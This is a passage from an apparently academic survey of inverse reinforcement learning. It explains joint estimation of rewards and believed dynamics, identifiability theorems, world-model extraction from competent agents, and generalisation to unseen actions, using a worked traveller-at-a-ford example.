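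Herman and colleagues also assumed in their test that the expert knew the true dynamics ($\theta_A=\theta_T$). This removes the hardest ambiguity, which is whether the expert avoided the forest because it was hard to cross or because the expert wrongly believed it was. If a real expert overestimated the difficulty, the estimated dynamics would fall between those shown by the recorded moves and those the expert believed in. Herman acknowledges this bias in the thesis and leaves the case where $\theta_A$ and $\theta_T$ differ to future work.

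The results also depend on how the expert chooses actions. The demonstrations in the main test came from the same softmax rule that the method assumes. Herman tried another version for an expert who works out the best action values but chooses noisily among the actions. At first, this version explained the demonstrations well but estimated the dynamics badly and performed poorly on the second map. It had distorted the forest transitions, which appeared rarely in the data, to fit the expert's choices more closely. Performance recovered when Herman added a prior that discouraged near-certain outcomes.

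Herman later used demonstrations from real people, who navigated a simulated robot through a hallway with other people in it. Joint estimation explained their behaviour more accurately than the same two competitors. This is better evidence that the method can cope with human choices, although there is no direct way to check whether the reward inferred in the hallway task is what the people wanted.

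### Optimistic dynamics in place of a reward

Wei and colleagues bring joint estimation to continuous control, where the states and actions are numbers such as joint angles and motor forces, and the equations above are too large to solve exactly. They estimate the reward and the believed dynamics by maximising the average, over the demonstrations, of

$$\log\pi(a|s;\,r,P_A)+\lambda\log P_A(s'|s,a)$$

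The first term rewards a good explanation of the expert's choices. The second rewards beliefs that predict what happened next, and $\lambda$ represents how accurate the observer thinks the expert's model is. Wei and colleagues treat this second term as a prior, although unlike most priors it depends on the recorded outcomes.

They describe a very small $\lambda$ as roughly equivalent to the method of Herman and colleagues. This comparison is fair when beliefs and reality have separate parameters. But the satellite test used one set of parameters for both, which gives the two terms equal weight and corresponds to $\lambda=1$.

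Without the second term, the fit can explain the expert's choices by modelling the expert as too optimistic. Wei and colleagues point out that the fit raises the reward for the expert's actions and also adjusts the believed dynamics, so that those actions seem to lead to better states and the alternatives to worse ones.

Suppose the traveller at the fork uses each route half the time, so the ford must be worth 8. The observer starts with $p=0.8$ and $c=2$, which makes the ford worth 6, and follows the gradient of the choice term. The action value $10p-c$ is ten times as sensitive to $p$ as to $c$, so each step changes $p$ ten times as much. The fit ends near $p=0.998$ and $c=1.98$. Nearly all of the increase in the ford's value therefore comes from a stronger inferred belief that the ford is safe.

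This answer depends on the units. If the observer had measured the cost in tens, the gradient would have weighted the two parameters equally and the fit would have ended at $p=0.9$ and $c=1$. Both answers fit the traveller's choices equally well. If four in five recorded crossings succeeded, adding the second term returns $p$ to 0.8, and the cost must then be 0 to explain those choices.

Wei and colleagues show how general the problem is. For any alternative dynamics $P'$, the reward

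$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}\big[P'(s'|s,a)-P_A(s'|s,a)\big]V(s')$$

leaves every action value, and so the policy, exactly as it was. If the new dynamics make an action lead to better states, the new reward for that action is lower by the same amount. They conclude that joint estimation without regularisation cannot in general recover the expert's reward. The argument needs a reward that can vary freely across states and actions, which the two weights in the satellite test could not do.

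A grid of 25 squares, where every move succeeds, illustrates the effect. The expert travels from the bottom left corner to the goal in the top right, and the observer has 100 demonstrations of 50 steps each. The inferred reward for each square is the logarithm of a target probability, whose true value is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. The table shows how much of the inferred probability falls on or next to the goal.

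| Method | On the goal | On the goal or the two squares beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics first, then reward | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Joint, $\lambda=0.001$ | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Joint, $\lambda=0.5$ | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Joint, $\lambda=10$ | 0.41 | 0.89 |

With a small $\lambda$, the joint method was no better than the two-stage one. Both learned dynamics that allowed illegal diagonal moves. The two-stage method's illegal moves went in random directions, while the joint method's tended to point towards the goal, as we would expect from falsely optimistic dynamics. A larger $\lambda$ reduced the illegal moves and concentrated the reward near the goal. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 10 made almost no further difference to the reward.

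### Why a well-informed expert leads to caution

A large $\lambda$ also makes the learned policy cautious in places the data do not cover. To explain why, Wei and colleagues rewrite the discounted log-probability of the expert's choices as

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_0)\big]+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^{t+1}\big(\mathbb{E}_{P_A}[V(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{P}[V(s')]\big)\Big]$$

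where the outer averages are over the expert's behaviour in the real world. The first term is the reward the expert collects. The second subtracts the value that the best softmax policy could achieve under the believed dynamics. The third is positive if the expert's actions lead to better states under the believed dynamics than they do in reality.

With a small $\lambda$, the fit can raise the total by making the believed dynamics too optimistic along the expert's path, which increases the third term. A large $\lambda$ keeps the believed dynamics accurate there, so the third term is close to zero. The fit can then improve only by raising the expert's reward or lowering the value of the best policy under the believed dynamics. It can't lower that value much by changing transitions that appear in the data, but it can make all other actions lead to bad states. A planner that uses this model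 will therefore avoid those actions.

The underlying idea is that a well-informed expert would have used a better route if there had been one. Suppose the traveller takes the road on all 100 trips. The observer has no crossings to count, and a lower $p$ always makes the traveller's choices more probable, so the fit pushes $p$ towards zero. Inverse Transition Learning uses avoided actions in a similar way, but it stops adjusting $p$ once the ford is worse than the road by the chosen tolerance. The approach of Wei and colleagues makes $p$ as low as the rest of the fit allows. This protects a planner from untested routes but makes $p$ a poor estimate of how dangerous the ford is.

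Wei and colleagues also bound how far the learned policy can fall short of the expert. The bound has one term for errors in predicting the expert's choices, which grows with $1/(1-\gamma)$, and another for errors in the dynamics, which grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. At $\gamma=0.99$, these factors are 100 and 10,000, so accurate dynamics matter greatly. But the bound assumes a limit on how much more often the learner visits any state-action pair than the expert. If the learner goes somewhere the expert never went, no such limit exists and the bound gives no guarantee. The caution described above is meant to prevent this.

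### Simulated robots

Wei and colleagues tested two versions of the method on three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D, in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The full version simulates what happens after the expert's action and after the learner's choice, then adjusts the reward and the dynamics to favour the expert's action. The simpler version assumes a large $\lambda$ from the start and compares real expert paths with simulated ones. Both represent the dynamics with a group of neural networks and improve the policy, the reward and the dynamics in turn.

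Each test supplied ten expert demonstrations and a separate, larger set of transitions from other behaviour. There were three such sets for each of three robots, making nine settings. These sets gave much more information about the dynamics than Herman and colleagues' method had, since it was given only the expert's own transitions. The comparison methods were two that copy behaviour without a transition model and two that learn the dynamics first and then infer the reward.

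The new methods did best in six of the nine settings and came very close to the best in two more. The clear exception was HalfCheetah with transition data containing little expert-like behaviour, where the two-stage method ML-IRL did best. ML-IRL penalises the policy for entering states where its model is uncertain. Wei and colleagues suggest that their approach was too cautious in that setting because the data covered so little of the expert's path. On Hopper, most methods performed about equally well.

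The full version beat the simpler one in seven settings, but its training was less stable, and its performance swung between near-optimal and mediocre. Wei and colleagues think noisy comparisons between simulated paths partly cause this instability, and that changing the dynamics during training probably adds to it.

These results show that joint estimation can produce good controllers from few demonstrations. They are weak evidence that it recovers what an expert wants or believes, because the scores measure only how well the robot moves. The tests also did not include experts with mistaken beliefs, and Wei and colleagues leave choosing a suitable prior for biased human demonstrators to future work. If a person misunderstands the controls, a large $\lambda$ would force the inferred beliefs towards the real dynamics, and the method would attribute the person's mistake to the reward instead.

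### Newer methods

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 address the same difficulties, but they mostly learn the dynamics from something other than the expert's choices. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) uses demonstrations that record states but no actions. The robot attempts the task itself and learns a dynamics model by predicting the results of its own actions. Meanwhile, it infers a reward from the expert's transitions and uses both to plan. Its model can cover actions the expert never took because the robot can try them. This is practical where a robot's failures are acceptable, but doctors cannot experiment on patients in the same way.

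Other researchers keep the two stages and try to limit the effect of errors in the first. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) aims for valid statistical conclusions about rewards when flexible methods estimate the policy and the dynamics. It requires the observer to control the errors in those estimates. This addresses Herman and colleagues' complaint about bias, but not their point that an expert's choices can improve the estimate of the dynamics.

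*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) mainly treats the reward as known, but one extension learns the reward and the dynamics together. The extension splits the error in a policy's predicted value into a part due to the reward and a part due to the dynamics, then trains the simulator against a policy chosen to maximize the combined error. Testing many policies should help expose the kind of trade-off that Wei and colleagues describe, because a wrong reward that cancels out wrong dynamics for one policy will usually fail to do so for another. But measuring the error requires some evidence about the true rewards, which demonstrations alone do not provide.

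Cautious use of learned models has also developed separately from reward inference. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes the reward as given and trains the dynamics model to make the policy perform as badly as the data allow, while the policy learns to do well anyway. The method outperformed a range of other methods on 12 noisy MuJoCo tasks and three tasks in controlling a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor. This suggests that much of the benefit of planning for the worst case does not depend on inferring an expert's beliefs.

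An observer who controls the environment can also choose the dynamics under which the expert gives each set of demonstrations, as the learner does in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Different dynamics reveal different parts of the reward, so the learner can pick those that will most reduce its remaining uncertainty about the reward.

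## Whether behaviour can separate cost from dynamics

Wei and colleagues showed that a change in the reward can cancel any change in the dynamics, so an observer cannot infer both from behaviour alone. Even when the observer knows the dynamics, many rewards fit the same policy.

### What one policy leaves open

The softmax choice rule can be written as $\log\pi(a|s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$. Replacing $Q$ with its definition from the soft Bellman equation and rearranging gives

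$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a|s)+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V(s')$$

Watching the agent for long enough gives the first term on the right, but no information about $V$. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that $V$ can be any function of the state. Each choice of $V$ gives exactly one reward, under which the agent would behave just as it did.

With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward consists of $nk$ numbers. The policy supplies only $n(k-1)$, because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so $n$ numbers remain free. In a grid of 25 squares with five actions, 25 of the 125 rewards are free. If the dynamics are also unknown, each of the 125 state-action pairs adds 24 unknown probabilities, or 3,000 in all.

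Potential-based shaping is a way of moving between the rewards that fit. Take any function $\Phi$, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state, and define

$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The agent now earns a bonus for heading towards states with a high potential and pays it back when it leaves them. To see that behaviour stays the same, try $V'(s)=V(s)-\Phi(s)$ in the soft Bellman equation:

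$$Q'(s,a)=r'(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\big[V(s')-\Phi(s')\big]=Q(s,a)-\Phi(s)$$

The terms in $\Phi(s')$ cancel. Every action in state $s$ loses the same amount, so the gaps between actions, and therefore the policy, do not change.

The cancellation works only because the bonus and the agent's planning use the same $P$. If the dynamics change to $\tilde P$ while the reward $r'$ stays fixed, each action keeps a leftover reward of

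$$\gamma\sum_{s'}\big[P(s'|s,a)-\tilde P(s'|s,a)\big]\Phi(s')$$

This leftover usually differs between actions, and then the agent's behaviour changes.

Suppose the ford succeeds with probability 0.8, the ford and the road each cost 2, and the goal is worth 10. Giving the goal a potential of 10 changes the immediate reward to $-2+10=8$ for the road and $-2+8=6$ for the ford, and leaves no further reward for arriving. A traveller with this new reward enjoys walking along roads and does not care about reaching the goal. They would still take the ford on 12% of trips, but would not take it more often if it became safer.

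When Ng, Harada and Russell introduced shaping in 1999, they added the bonus for the transition that occurs rather than the average bonus under $P$. With this version, the traveller would collect the 10 only on reaching the goal, so a safer ford would earn a larger bonus on average, and shaping would not change the best policy in any environment. An observer who infers one number for each state and action has already averaged the bonus over the old transitions, so shaping can change the best policy when the transitions change.

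### After the bridge

At the fork, the observer knew only that $10p-c=6$, where $p$ is the traveller's believed chance of crossing and $c$ is the cost. Suppose someone now builds a bridge at the ford. The traveller knows that the bridge makes crossing certain, and that crossing it takes as much effort as wading did. The road is still worth 8.

| Explanation of the earlier trips | Value of crossing by the bridge | Predicted share of trips that cross |
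|---|---|---|
| Ford succeeds 80% of the time and costs 2 | 8 | 50% |
| Ford succeeds 60% of the time and costs nothing | 10 | 88% |
| Ford always succeeds and costs 4 | 6 | 12% |

The choice between these explanations matters for deciding whether to build the bridge, but not for predicting trips over the old ford.

Doubling the worth of the goal would distinguish the three explanations. The road would be worth 18 and the ford 14, 12 or 16, depending on the explanation, so the traveller would use the ford on 1.8%, 0.2% or 12% of trips. Some other changes would not distinguish them. If a handrail lowered the effort of wading by 1 and left the risk unchanged, the ford's value would rise from 6 to 7 under all three explanations, and the traveller would use it on 27% of trips in each case.

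Observers can sometimes avoid choosing between costs and dynamics. Rawat and Rust note that when a government policy has varied enough in the past, economists can include it as a variable in a model of behaviour and predict some of its effects without inferring preferences. In the traveller example, the observer would need records from other bridges.

### Watching the agent under different dynamics

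A change of conditions that makes the explanations disagree can also show which is right. Suppose two agents share a reward but face different dynamics $P_1$ and $P_2$, or have different discount factors. The formula for the reward must give the same answer for both, so

$$\log\frac{\pi_1(a|s)}{\pi_2(a|s)}=\Big[v_2(s)-\gamma_2\sum_{s'}P_2(s'|s,a)v_2(s')\Big]-\Big[v_1(s)-\gamma_1\sum_{s'}P_1(s'|s,a)v_1(s')\Big]$$

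The observer knows the left-hand side from the two policies, which gives $nk$ linear equations for the $2n$ unknown values. These equations always leave one degree of freedom, because adding the same constant to every reward never affects behaviour. Cao and colleagues prove that if the two environments differ enough, the observer can recover the reward up to that constant.

*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the precise meaning of "enough" in terms of shaping. Identification fails if some pair of potentials, one for each environment, changes the reward in the same non-trivial way under both sets of dynamics, because two different rewards would then fit the behaviour in both environments.

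Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the condition into a test that a computer can run. They write the equations as a matrix and compute its rank, which is the number of independent equations. With $n$ states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank is $2n-1$. In 100 randomly generated cases with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always the required 35. The rank condition also held on a grid of 100 squares where the environments differed only in how often the agent moved at random, 20% or 40% of the time.

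If the observer only has estimates of the transitions, tiny errors can change the rank. Rolland and colleagues therefore also give a condition that requires the equations to be independent by more than the estimation error could explain.

Suppose that, at the fork, half of all trips cross by the new bridge. The crossing must then be worth 8, so $c=2$, and the equation from the earlier trips gives $p=0.8$. The observer can separate cost from dynamics here only because the worth of the goal was known. If the goal is worth an unknown amount $g$, the observer can still infer from the bridge that $c=2$, because both routes now lead to the goal for certain. But the earlier trips then give only $g(1-p)=2$, which fits both a goal worth 10 with $p=0.8$ and a goal worth 20 with $p=0.9$.

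The theorem avoids this problem by assuming the observer knows the dynamics in both environments. Cao and colleagues estimate these dynamics from recorded outcomes, so the method recovers the reward only if the agent's beliefs about the dynamics are correct.

A deadline can provide some of the same information about the reward as a second environment. An agent with ten steps left chooses differently from one with two steps left, although its reward for each action is the same. Cao and colleagues show that these differences can identify the reward up to a constant if the reward at the deadline is known and the actions have sufficiently varied effects.

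Adding demonstrators in the same environment helps less. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) study several imperfect demonstrators, each with a known limit on how far it falls short of the best policy. The set of rewards consistent with all these limits can only shrink as demonstrators are added. But it still contains a constant reward, under which all behaviour is equally good, so they need further rules to exclude such answers.

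### Preferences that never affect a choice

Rolland and colleagues also prove that observing more experts, however many, cannot identify the reward if part of the state evolves independently of the agent and the rest of the state. A traveller who loves rain and one who hates it will choose the same routes if no route changes the weather, so an observer could add any reward for rain and fit the behaviour equally well.

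This kind of ignorance does no harm as long as the weather stays beyond the agent's control. Rolland and colleagues therefore ask for something weaker than identification, namely that every reward that fits two experts also produces the right policy in a third environment. They find that this holds exactly when watching a third expert there would narrow down the reward no further. The observer can check this from the three sets of dynamics, without the third expert. Adding the third environment to the matrix must raise its rank by exactly $n$, the number of new unknown values.

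A test of the condition used a windy grid with 400 states. Each state combined a square with a wind direction, and the wind pushed the agent one square. The reward was never identifiable. After four experts, each facing a different mix of winds, further experts added no information about the reward. A planner using the recovered reward then found the right policy for a new mix of winds, although that reward was wrong.

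In another test, a simulated firm chose how much to invest while its productivity varied independently of its choices. The rank was 552, well short of the 799 needed to identify the reward. Rewards inferred from firms facing shocks of size 0.02 and 0.04 still correctly predicted behaviour under shocks of size 0.6. When Rolland and colleagues restricted the reward to a weighted sum of output, existing capital and new investment, the method recovered the weights exactly.

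### Watching the agent pursue different goals

Doubling the value of the traveller's goal separated the three explanations without changing the river. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) use changing goals to infer an agent's dynamics from its policy. They assume an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions, and some route from every state to every other. The observer gives the agent a goal and sees what it does.

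A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching a particular state and then taking a particular action, or a choice between several such sequences. The number of steps is the goal's depth, $n$. Richens and colleagues do not assume that the agent follows the softmax rule or maximises a reward. They assume only that it is competent: for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. They then prove that the policy determines an estimate $\hat P$ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

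$$\big|\hat P(s'|s,a)-P(s'|s,a)\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(s'|s,a)\big(1-P(s'|s,a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The error shrinks as the agent becomes able to handle longer goals. Even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it still meets the bound on very long goals.

The extraction procedure estimates the traveller's $p$ through a series of bets. The observer asks for ten crossings, and the traveller uses an initial action to bet either that at most $k$ will succeed or that more than $k$ will. The observer starts with a low $k$ and raises it until the traveller switches to "at most $k$". A traveller who believes that $p=0.8$ gives "at most 7" a 32% chance and "at most 8" a 62% chance, so the switch comes at 8. The procedure subtracts a half from this $k$ and divides by the number of crossings, which gives 0.75. With 100 crossings, the switch comes at 80 and the estimate is 0.795.

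Both bets involve the same ten crossings, so a dislike of wading would not favour either. The procedure therefore avoids confusing $p$ with $c$.

Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent cares only about the immediate result of its next action, its policy does not constrain any transition probability. An observer can learn at most which action is best for each immediate goal, and the agent's choices would also be optimal in a world where all actions had identical effects. Repeated attempts make it possible to measure a transition probability, because the point at which the agent switches its choice depends on the size of that probability.

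In their experiment, agents learned a random environment with 20 states and five actions by wandering through it for 500 to 10,000 steps. Each agent built a model from that experience and planned with it. The extraction procedure took only the resulting choices as input. It used a simpler kind of bet, comparing a run of successes with a run of failures. The table shows the procedure's average error in the transition probabilities.

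| Maximum depth setting | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee for any of them. The procedure still worked when the agents did well on average. Making the goals longer hardly helped beyond a setting of 50, but giving the agents more experience helped a great deal. This is probably because the procedure had by then recovered the agents' models, and the remaining error was in the models themselves.

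An observer could therefore use the procedure to find either the real dynamics or the dynamics the agent believes in, depending on what else they know. If the agent succeeds in the real world, the estimate describes the real dynamics. Richens and colleagues show that if the agent is competent only under its own model, the same mathematics recovers that model. For example, a traveller who wrongly thinks the ford never fails would keep betting on more successes until $k$ reached 10.

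This is strong evidence that goals can identify dynamics in principle, but the procedure's requirements are hard to meet with people or animals. The agent must accept artificial goals on request and choose accurately between nearly equal chances. The proof also covers only deterministic agents that can see the full state. Reddy and colleagues' Lunar Lander players pursued nine known goals, far fewer and less varied than the procedure needs.

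### Certifying one transition at a time

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that no realistic agent is competent at everything. They prove that any imperfect agent whose choices depend only on the current state and goal will exceed any fixed limit on failure once goals become deep enough. Such an agent may still know some transitions well, so they test one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends on that transition alone.

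Their bets compare exactly $r$ successes in $n$ attempts with exactly $r+1$. For an agent with a failure rate of $\delta$ below 0.5 on these goals, the error is at most

$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)}+\frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(s'|s,a)\big(1-P(s'|s,a)\big)$$

For a crossing with $p=0.8$, 100 attempts and $\delta=0.01$, the bound from Lu and colleagues is about 0.007, while the general bound from Richens and colleagues is 0.057. The new bound is tighter for moderate $n$, but Lu and colleagues compare it only with that general bound. For small $\delta$ and large $n$, Richens and colleagues also give a rate of $\delta/\sqrt n+1/n$, which shrinks at least as fast as the new bound.

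A more important limitation is that to certify a transition, the observer must already know its true probability or have a good estimate from a simulator or records. The procedure checks whether the agent's bets are consistent with that probability, so it is useful for finding where an agent's model can be trusted, but not for discovering unknown dynamics.

Lu and colleagues explain why outside knowledge is necessary. If an agent performs badly on a set of goals, an observer can construct a false model of the world in which the same policy performs well. The observer cannot tell from behaviour alone where the model is wrong, or even that it is wrong, and so cannot distinguish an incompetent agent in the real world from a competent one in the imagined world.

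In experiments by Lu and colleagues, the estimates for certified transitions became more accurate as $n$ grew, while those for uncertified transitions did not. This result partly follows from the method, since certification removes transitions where the bets differ from the truth. They also ran a more practical test in a maze with 625 cells. When they placed a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door, but when they placed a pen and paper at uncertified ones, it often got stuck in loops.

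### Assuming part of the answer

Most observers can change neither the river nor the traveller's goals, and must assume something instead. A common choice is to fix the reward of one action in every state. A doctor's observer might assume that giving no treatment has no cost of its own. If $a_0$ is this action and its reward is 0, then

$$0=\log\pi(a_0|s)+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a_0)V(s')$$

Each state gives one such equation and one unknown value, and the system always has a unique solution when $\gamma<1$. Once the observer has $V$, they can compute everything else from the formula for the reward. One policy in one environment is then enough to recover the reward, provided the observer knows the dynamics.

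Suppose the assumption is wrong, and the true reward of $a_0$ is $k(s)$. Let $w(s)$ be the discounted total of $k$ that an agent would collect by taking $a_0$ for ever from state $s$. The observer's solution for $V$ is then too low by $w(s)$, and the inferred reward is

$$\hat r(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,w(s')-w(s)$$

This is potential-based shaping with $w$ as the potential. The mistake therefore cannot be detected from the original data, but it can distort predictions once the dynamics change. The mistake is harmless if $k$ is the same in every state, because the whole reward then shifts by a constant. For example, a doctor's dislike of withholding treatment doesn't distort predictions if it is equally strong for every patient, but it can if it is stronger when the patient is very ill.

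A similar error can occur at the fork. An observer who knows that $p=0.8$ and assumes that the goal is worth 10 will predict that half of all trips use the bridge. If the goal is actually worth 20, 88% of trips will use it.

Another option is to assume that the reward depends only on the state, not on the action. Cao and colleagues show the condition under which this assumption identifies the reward from a single expert. Rolland and colleagues point out that the same condition identifies a general reward from two experts who differ only in their discount factors. It requires the actions to have sufficiently varied effects. A state-only reward would be a poor assumption at the fork, where wading itself may be unpleasant.

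### Preferences and irrationality

All these results assume some link between what an agent wants and what it does, such as the softmax rule or a limit on failure. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens if the observer has to infer that link too. They model an agent as a reward plus a planner, where a planner is any rule that turns rewards into behaviour. A false belief about the dynamics is one of many flaws a planner might have.

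Many pairs of planner and reward produce the same policy. One pairs a perfectly rational planner with a reward for doing whatever the agent does. Another pairs a reward of zero with a planner that ignores rewards and follows a fixed list of actions. In the most troubling pair, the agent wants the opposite of what we thought, and its planner always pursues the opposite of what it wants. At the fork, this would be a traveller who dreads the goal but chooses whichever option is worse by that standard.

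More environments do not help, because the reversed traveller would respond to the bridge exactly as the ordinary one would. Cao and colleagues' theorem excludes the reversed traveller by fixing the planner in advance.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not identify the true pair either. Any pair that produces the policy contains a complete description of it, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The three odd pairs are hardly more complex than the policy, because each adds only a short instruction. The true pair probably contains more information, since it also specifies which of a person's actions are mistakes. A preference for simplicity may therefore count against the true pair.

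Critics reply that the same argument would apply to physics. Physicists also split what they observe into laws and initial conditions, and someone could invent equally odd splits there, such as a "law" that lists every event. If simplicity works in physics, it may work for preferences. But the comparison only partly holds, because two splits that predict the same events serve a physicist equally well, while they can lead an assistant that acts on someone's inferred reward to do very different things. If it pursues the reversed reward, it will do the worst thing it can for that person, even though it predicted their behaviour perfectly.

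Another reply is that the shortest description of human behaviour may contain a planner and a reward, which an observer could then extract. But if the shortest description is in terms of neurons, it need not contain anything that resembles a reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need normative assumptions about how behaviour relates to preferences, which observation alone cannot supply. Such assumptions may still be easy to find, since hardly anyone would propose that a traveller dreads every place they walk to. But the argument shows that the methods for inferring false beliefs depend on the limits they place on the planner. Reddy and colleagues allow their users to be wrong about the controls but not to act against their own goals, and this restriction, rather than the data, rules out the reversed explanation.

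### Costs as beliefs

Active inference, a theory of behaviour from neuroscience, appears to remove the need to separate costs from dynamics by replacing costs with beliefs. Friston, Samothrakis and Montague proposed in 2012 that an agent's rewards could be treated as part of its prior beliefs about state transitions and about where it will end up. A traveller would then walk to the goal because the traveller expects to arrive and acts to make that expectation come true, rather than because arriving is rewarding.

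The formal theory still has two components. Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, specify an agent by a prediction model, which gives the probable results of each action, and a preference model, which gives the paths the agent prefers. An action is more likely if it has a lower expected free energy:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\text{predicted paths}\,\big\|\,\text{preferred paths}\big)+\text{ambiguity}$$

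Ambiguity measures how uncertain the agent would be about its observations even if it knew the true state. It is zero for a traveller who can see whether the crossing succeeded. The logarithm of a path's preferred probability serves as its reward, so a reward of 10 for reaching the goal becomes a "belief" that arriving is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely as failing.

Writing out the divergence for the ford gives $10p-c+H(p)$ in place of $10p-c$, where $H(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$ measures how unpredictable the crossing is. The road's value is still 8, since its outcome is certain. The observed 12% now implies that

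$$10p-c+H(p)=6$$

This is again one equation with two unknowns. A ford that succeeds 80% of the time now has to cost 2.5 rather than 2, while one that never fails still costs 4. With $p=0.8$, the theory predicts that 38% of trips will use the bridge, compared with 50% under the softmax rule. Active inference therefore makes a different, experimentally testable assumption about how uncertainty affects choice, but it leaves the same ambiguity between preferences and predictions.

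Calling both parts beliefs also hides a practical difference between them. An accurate record of failed crossings should change what the traveller predicts but not what they prefer.

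## Actions and conditions the demonstrations never show

Researchers infer costs and dynamics largely to use them in situations the expert never faced. Arora and Doshi call this generalisation, and they include unfamiliar states and actions as well as tasks with new starting points. A situation can be new because it involves an action the expert never took in a familiar state, a new goal, or new dynamics. An inferred cost function and an inferred transition model help in these situations in different ways.

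| What is new | What an inferred cost function offers | What an inferred transition model offers |
|---|---|---|
| An action never taken in a familiar state | A price, but only if the action resembles others and the observer knows where it leads | A limit on how good the action is, or a prediction if similar actions appear in the data |
| A new goal | The costs of travelling, if the old goal's reward is separate from them | Predictions for the actions in the data, which stay valid |
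| New dynamics | The agent's preferences, if the old dynamics have not leaked into them | Predictions only for the parts of the world that did not change |

### An action the expert never takes

Suppose a traveller can leave a village by path $a$ or path $b$. In the fog, path $a$ leads to a mill 70% of the time, to an inn 20% of the time and to a marsh 10% of the time. The traveller wants to reach the mill, which is worth 10, and the two paths are equally tiring. The observer knows all this but has no record of path $b$, because the traveller always takes $a$.

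If $b$ leads to the mill with probability $q$, then $b$ is worth $10q$ and $a$ is worth 7. A traveller who knew both paths and chose the better one would take $b$ if $q$ were above 0.7, so the observer can conclude that $q\le 0.7$. This is only an upper limit, so path $b$ might lead to the mill 69% of the time or never.

The softmax choice rule tightens the upper limit on $q$. If the traveller takes $a$ on all 100 recorded trips, we can be 95% confident that the chance of choosing $b$ is below about 3%. Path $b$ must then be worth at least 3.5 less than $a$, which puts $q$ at 0.35 or below. More trips like these would reduce the upper limit but never give a lower one, because the traveller would also avoid $b$ if it were far worse.

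Now suppose the traveller wants to reach the inn instead. Path $a$ leads there 20% of the time. Path $b$ might always lead there or always lead to the marsh, since both are consistent with $q\le 0.7$, so the observer can't tell which path is better for the new goal. If the inn and the mill were the only destinations, the limit on $q$ would still show that $b$ is at least as good as $a$. Path $a$ would reach the mill 70% of the time and the inn 30%, and because $q\le 0.7$, $b$ would reach the inn at least 30% of the time.

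In a longer task, as in Inverse Transition Learning, the expert's choice limits only the average value of the states that $b$ leads to. A new goal changes those values, and the expert's choice may not limit the new average. This helps explain why the method lost most of its lead over simple counting when Benac and colleagues reversed the rewards in their random worlds.

Inferring a cost for $b$ raises the same difficulty, because an observer has to know an action's consequences to infer its cost. An observer who knows that $b$ leads to the mill 90% of the time can infer that it must cost at least 2 more than $a$, since otherwise the traveller would use it. An observer who doesn't know where $b$ leads knows only that $10q-c\le 7$, where $c$ is the extra cost. The traveller may avoid $b$ because it is steep or because it leads somewhere else.

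### Structure that carries over

Observers fill these gaps by assuming that different states and actions have something in common. Herman and colleagues' satellite map would have needed 10,000 transition parameters instead of 45 if every square had its own model of each action. Because all the forest squares shared the same models, a step east in one forest was evidence about steps east in every forest, including those on the second map.

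Shared structure also makes an upper limit more useful. Suppose every move through forest succeeds with the same unknown probability, and the expert's detours imply that this probability is at most 0.4. The limit then applies to every forest move, whatever the destination, whereas the limit on $q$ in the village applied only to the mill.

A cost function can generalize across states that share features. If the observer infers that an expert dislikes mud, the same weight applies to every muddy square, even those the expert never visited. But a planner using this weight must still know which moves lead into the mud. Places assumed to be similar may also differ. If one of the woods is a swamp, a model shared across them will wrongly predict that the agent can cross it as easily as the others.

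### New goals under the old dynamics

If only the rewards change, the recorded transitions remain valid. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2025) describes how an analyst could predict the effect of a new incentive without an explicit transition model. The analyst adds the incentive to the inferred reward for each recorded step, then runs a standard algorithm that learns a policy from recorded data. If the dynamics change, the analyst has to estimate the transition model, adjust it and plan with it.

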